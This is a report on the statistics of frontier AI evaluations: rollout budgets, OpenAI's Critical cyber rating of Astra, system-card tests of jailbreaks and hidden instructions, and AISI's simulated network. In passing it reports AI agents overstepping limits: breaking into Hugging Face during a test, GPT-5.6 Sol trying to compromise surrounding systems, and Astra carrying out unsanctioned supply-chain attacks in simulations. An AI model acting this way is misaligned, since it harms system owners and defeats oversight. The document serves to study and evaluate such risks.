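Suppose a developer has 2.5 billion tokens, the number logged in the original HAL study. At HAL's average price, they cost $40,000, though good caching would make long rollouts cheaper. The developer can run 1,000 rollouts of 2.5 million tokens or 50 rollouts of 50 million, with a different item each time. The table assumes that the items are independent and that every rollout uses its full budget:

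| | 1,000 short rollouts | 50 long rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per rollout | $40 | $800 |
| 95% interval at a 50% pass rate | ±3 points | ±14 points |
| Upper bound on the failure rate if no failures appear | 0.3% | 6% |
| Chance of seeing a behaviour that needs 10 million tokens and appears in 5% of long rollouts | 0% | 92% |

The short rollouts can measure how often something happens in tasks of limited length, such as whether a pass rate of 60% falls short of a 70% threshold, or whether a common kind of request leads to sabotage in more than 1 case in 300. Running more of them does not show what happens after 2.5 million tokens.

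The long rollouts can show whether a model can do something at all when it has the resources, and a few verified successes may be enough to trigger stronger safeguards. But the rollouts don't give a useful estimate of the success rate, because one success in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 0.1% to about 11%. Finding no instances of a behaviour is also weak evidence that it is absent, since a behaviour that occurs in 1% of long rollouts has only a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50.

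The advantage of the short rollouts shrinks if the items are related. With 1,000 items from 100 seeds and a correlation of 0.5 between items from the same seed, the interval widens from ±3 to ±7 points. A developer with few distinct scenarios therefore gives up less precision by choosing long rollouts.

Here, "twenty times as long" means 20 times as many tokens. If the software resends the whole history at every turn, that budget allows only about 4.5 times as many turns. Summarising the history, as AISI did, allows many more.

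The developer could also use the 1,000 short rollouts to make 20 attempts at each of 50 items. McFadyen and colleagues tested a similar choice by using a fixed budget for each task on either one long attempt or ten short ones, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Ten short attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro. On the software tests and FrontierMath, dividing the budget helped only when the total was close to the highest tested. The newest models sometimes did worse with ten attempts than with one. Repeated short attempts are therefore a poor substitute for one long attempt on long agent tasks.

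A mixed design can partly answer both questions. Suppose the developer runs 1,000 items with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per item, and a program detects when the target has solved one. The target solves 600 items using an average of 1 million tokens each and runs out of tokens on the other 400, for a total of 1.6 billion tokens. Continuing all 400 to 50 million tokens each could take another 19 billion, so over 90% of the tokens would go to items that the target failed at first.

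Instead, the developer continues a random 40 of the 400, which takes at most 1.9 billion tokens. If the target solves 8 of these, or 20%, the estimated pass rate at the larger budget is:

60% + (40% × 20%) = 68%

The mixed design has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Using the same 3.5 billion tokens only for rollouts with the full 50-million-token limit would cover about 170 items and give a standard error of 3.6 points. The mixed design also measures the pass rate at the smaller budget more precisely, with a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 3.8.

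This works for capability tests because a solved task needs no more tokens. The equivalent in a sabotage test is to continue a random sample of the rollouts without sabotage so far. Continuing only the suspicious ones would find more sabotage for the same money, but the developer could no longer use the simple calculation above to estimate how common sabotage is.

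## How developers and institutes use synthetic tests in release decisions

After running its tests, a developer still has to decide what the results mean. OpenAI did this partly in public in the summer of 2026, when it took 25 days to move from suspecting that its unreleased model Astra had Critical cyber capability to concluding that it did. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general goal.

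### How OpenAI rated Astra

The first announcement was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August. Based on a few days of preliminary tests and the views of experts, the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The announcement includes no test names or scores, so outsiders could not judge how close the decision was.

Based on the suspicion alone, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

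By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. Some of it came from Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, an automated test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that Astra had seen some of the test material in training.

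OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. The text of the announcement gives neither the success rates nor the number of attempts at each flaw. A set of 20 flaws can confirm a large improvement but not a modest one. With one attempt per flaw and success rates near 50%, two models would have to differ by about 31 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models flaw by flaw would lower that threshold somewhat.

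During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Readers could not have learned this from the score alone, because the items only called for attacks on known flaws.

Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This was the most direct evidence, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in protected systems, while ExploitBench uses known ones. Deciding whether Astra met the threshold still took judgement, since the threshold refers to "many" such systems and the announcement describes expert tests on two.

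The items came from real flaws in real software, and OpenAI dealt with contamination by collecting newer flaws instead of generating new items. OpenAI did not describe any model-written questions in this evidence.

### Generated tests of Astra's safeguards

Synthetic material played a larger part in deciding whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which came out with the model on 3 September, describes tests from several sources:

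| Test | Source of the items | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts meant to draw out harmful help) | Attacker models | High refusal rates |
| Attempts by users to override a developer's instructions | Automated attacker | 99.99% resisted |
| Malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files | Automated attacker | 99.79% resisted |
| Difficult conversations | Real use | On a par with GPT-5.6 Sol or better |
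| Coding work inside OpenAI | More than 54,000 internal tasks | About half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol |

OpenAI gives 95% intervals for the jailbreak results, but its description of the set omits the number of prompts. The attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to score poorly on them. Suppose two equally robust models each fail on a random 10% of 1,000 prompts. If a developer keeps only the 100 prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will refuse none of them and the newer one about 90%.

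OpenAI did not filter its set that strictly, and it warns readers that the older models' scores are low for this reason. It also took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This guards against a different problem, where a model learns to resist one attacker's style but remains vulnerable to others.

OpenAI retired two older tests of hidden instructions because recent models passed nearly everything, and it calls the 99.99% result saturated too. But small differences near the top can still matter in a test of safeguards. On hidden instructions, Astra's failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. An attacker who could make 300 independent attempts would still have about a 47% chance of at least one success at a failure rate of 0.21%, compared with 3% at 0.01%. Telling those two rates apart takes thousands of items, so cheap generated prompts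 are worth running in bulk here.

The 54,000 coding tasks illustrate the same need. If serious flags appeared in 1 task in 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and at half that rate for Astra, the counts would be about 54 and 27, which is a clear difference. With 5,400 tasks, the counts would be about 5 and 3, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without being asked. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test during which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and added tempting opportunities to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol made such attempts in 56% of tests and Astra made none. OpenAI does not say how many tests it ran. If it ran only 20, finding no attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to 14%.

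Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added an explanation of how this test related to Astra's training and a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Later that month, AISI reported new simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both results may be correct, because the scenarios were different. A reader who saw only one of them would have misjudged how widely Astra's improvement applied.

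### The revision of the Preparedness Framework

In its May governance framework for Californian and European law, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. Less than three months later, the company found the Preparedness Framework too narrow. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training as well as deployment. It had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

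OpenAI gave no date for the new version and kept using the existing thresholds. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Critical in November.

The change of approach increases the computing needed for testing. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and Astra models must pass alignment tests before staff can use them widely. Testing ten checkpoints instead of one finished model would multiply the rollouts by ten. OpenAI also monitors every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and it estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing. With both ten checkpoints and monitoring, a suite of agent tests would need about 12 times as much computing.

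The monitoring is there because a test of dangerous capability can itself do damage, as the Hugging Face breach showed. AISI reported a similar problem on a smaller scale, when an agent behaved in unsanctioned ways during one of its routine cyber tests. By October, AISI had tightened the security of its test environment.

### AISI's simulated company network

Outside testers can check a developer's rating by giving the model a different task. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no weak route planted by staff for models to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network's builders spent five months on it with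 the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

AISI tested three OpenAI models on it, with no human help:

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The test conditions favoured the models. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company with active defenders might have stopped some of these attacks.

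Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% lower limit of about 76% on the success rate, but only for this network under these conditions. In the terms of the variance formula, AISI ran one item 12 times, which measures chance variation between attempts but not variation between networks. Repeating the test was still sensible, because the network took five months to build and 12 runs at the median price cost only about $2,000.

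AISI could learn a lot from one network about whether a model can break in, because a model that does so repeatedly without help clearly has the ability. Constantin reports that AISI considers the results to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. Even at a 76% success rate, $168 per attempt comes to about $220 per success, which also indicates who could afford such an attack.

A developer could not have learned this from short questions, however many it ran. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that passes 95% of single steps completes the whole attack 19% of the time, and one that passes 99% completes it 72% of the time, but the two would score only 4 points apart on a set of short questions. Real agents can also recover from a failed step, an ability that short questions do not measure. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses,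 run experiments and repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier networks.

Partial progress can also separate models when most attempts fail. The Last Ones, one of AISI's earlier and weaker networks, had 32 steps, and in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The completion rate is less precise, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 11% to 60%.

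Results from the testing company Irregular, which examined GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI's September release, show how much the choice of task matters. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. Tests on real software and hardware gave a wider spread:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
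|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the tasks are for models. Its zero at the top level should also be read with caution, because OpenAI's experts had judged the same model Critical. Failure on one group of tasks is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability when other testers have seen it succeed elsewhere.

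Zero Energy now has the opposite problem, because both Astra models succeed on it every time. Success rates on this network therefore cannot distinguish them from a stronger successor, although time and cost still can for a while. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network to remain useful for much longer.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

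METR faces the same difficulty with its time horizons, which it measures at a 50% success rate, whereas AISI used 80%. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

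The older tasks were becoming too easy for the newest models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Horizons grew by a little less than two doublings a year between 2019 and 2025, so the interval's more than 12-fold range covers about two years of progress at that rate. The estimate would not settle a decision based on an indicative threshold of 8, 20 or 40 hours, because all three fall within the interval.

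Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a shortage of very long tasks, and for many of those the human completion time is only a guess. Adding thousands of short items would not narrow the interval, and long tasks are expensive even before a model attempts them. If three specialists each worked through 50 tasks of 40 hours, measuring the human times alone would take 6,000 hours of skilled work.

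Some of the uncertainty comes from converting human time into difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

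*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Release decisions usually depend on whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, and METR's data are weaker evidence of that than of the speed of progress.

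According to its update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Designing an evaluation is harder than filling in a taxonomy or writing variations on a scenario, where people have already decided what to test. The finding suggests that, for now, models are better at expanding an existing test than at deciding what to test next.

### Test scores and real threats

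Even an accurate score does not show how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes this criticism by comparing an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. A state weapons programme already has most of the rungs, including laboratories, materials and trained staff, while a novice has few. The same model, with the same test score, could therefore give the state programme the last help it needs but leave the novice far short.

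The essay recommends tests that name a specific attacker and a specific harm, then compare what the attacker can do with and without the model. Two biology studies it cites made this kind of comparison and found different results for different tasks. In the first, non-experts who used a frontier model had higher odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, by a factor of 4.7, than people who used only the internet. In the second, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing several stages of the practical work.

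Multiplying the odds of success by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 1% to about 4.5%, but a rate of 10% to about 34%, so the danger depends on how many people could have succeeded without the model. The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If it had two equal groups and about 10% of people succeeded, only a difference of roughly 10 percentage points or more between the groups would have been statistically significant.

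One reply is that automated tests only need to give early warning. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August on suspicion, without waiting for proof, and if the suspicion had been wrong, the work would have been delayed by some weeks. Tools such as AISI's optstop, which ends a test once its results are precise or stable enough, can also make routine screening cheaper.

That reply holds as long as the test can still distinguish between models. Once every new model scores 100%, they all trigger the warning, so it carries no information. The reply is also stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, so a realistic simulation comes close to the harm, but a perfect score on written biology questions leaves all the laboratory work untested. Even for cybersecurity, *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology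 and the NCSC, cautions that synthetic environments give only "a limited understanding" of the real world.

### What published reports can establish

Some thresholds can't be measured with any question set. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI research, which the company meets if AI has plausibly made its overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. A test can measure whether a model completes research tasks, but this threshold concerns the whole company's rate of progress. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's outside investigation that Anthropic had already met it.

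Readers cannot settle that disagreement because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report either.

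A developer's report can establish what the company decided, when, and which results it cited, but not which tests it ran and left out. If a developer compares two equally safe models on 20 independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one test will favour the new model by a statistically significant margin through luck alone. Reporting only that test would mislead readers, even with a correctly calculated confidence interval. A full list of the tests run, with the number of items and attempts for each, would let readers check for selective reporting.
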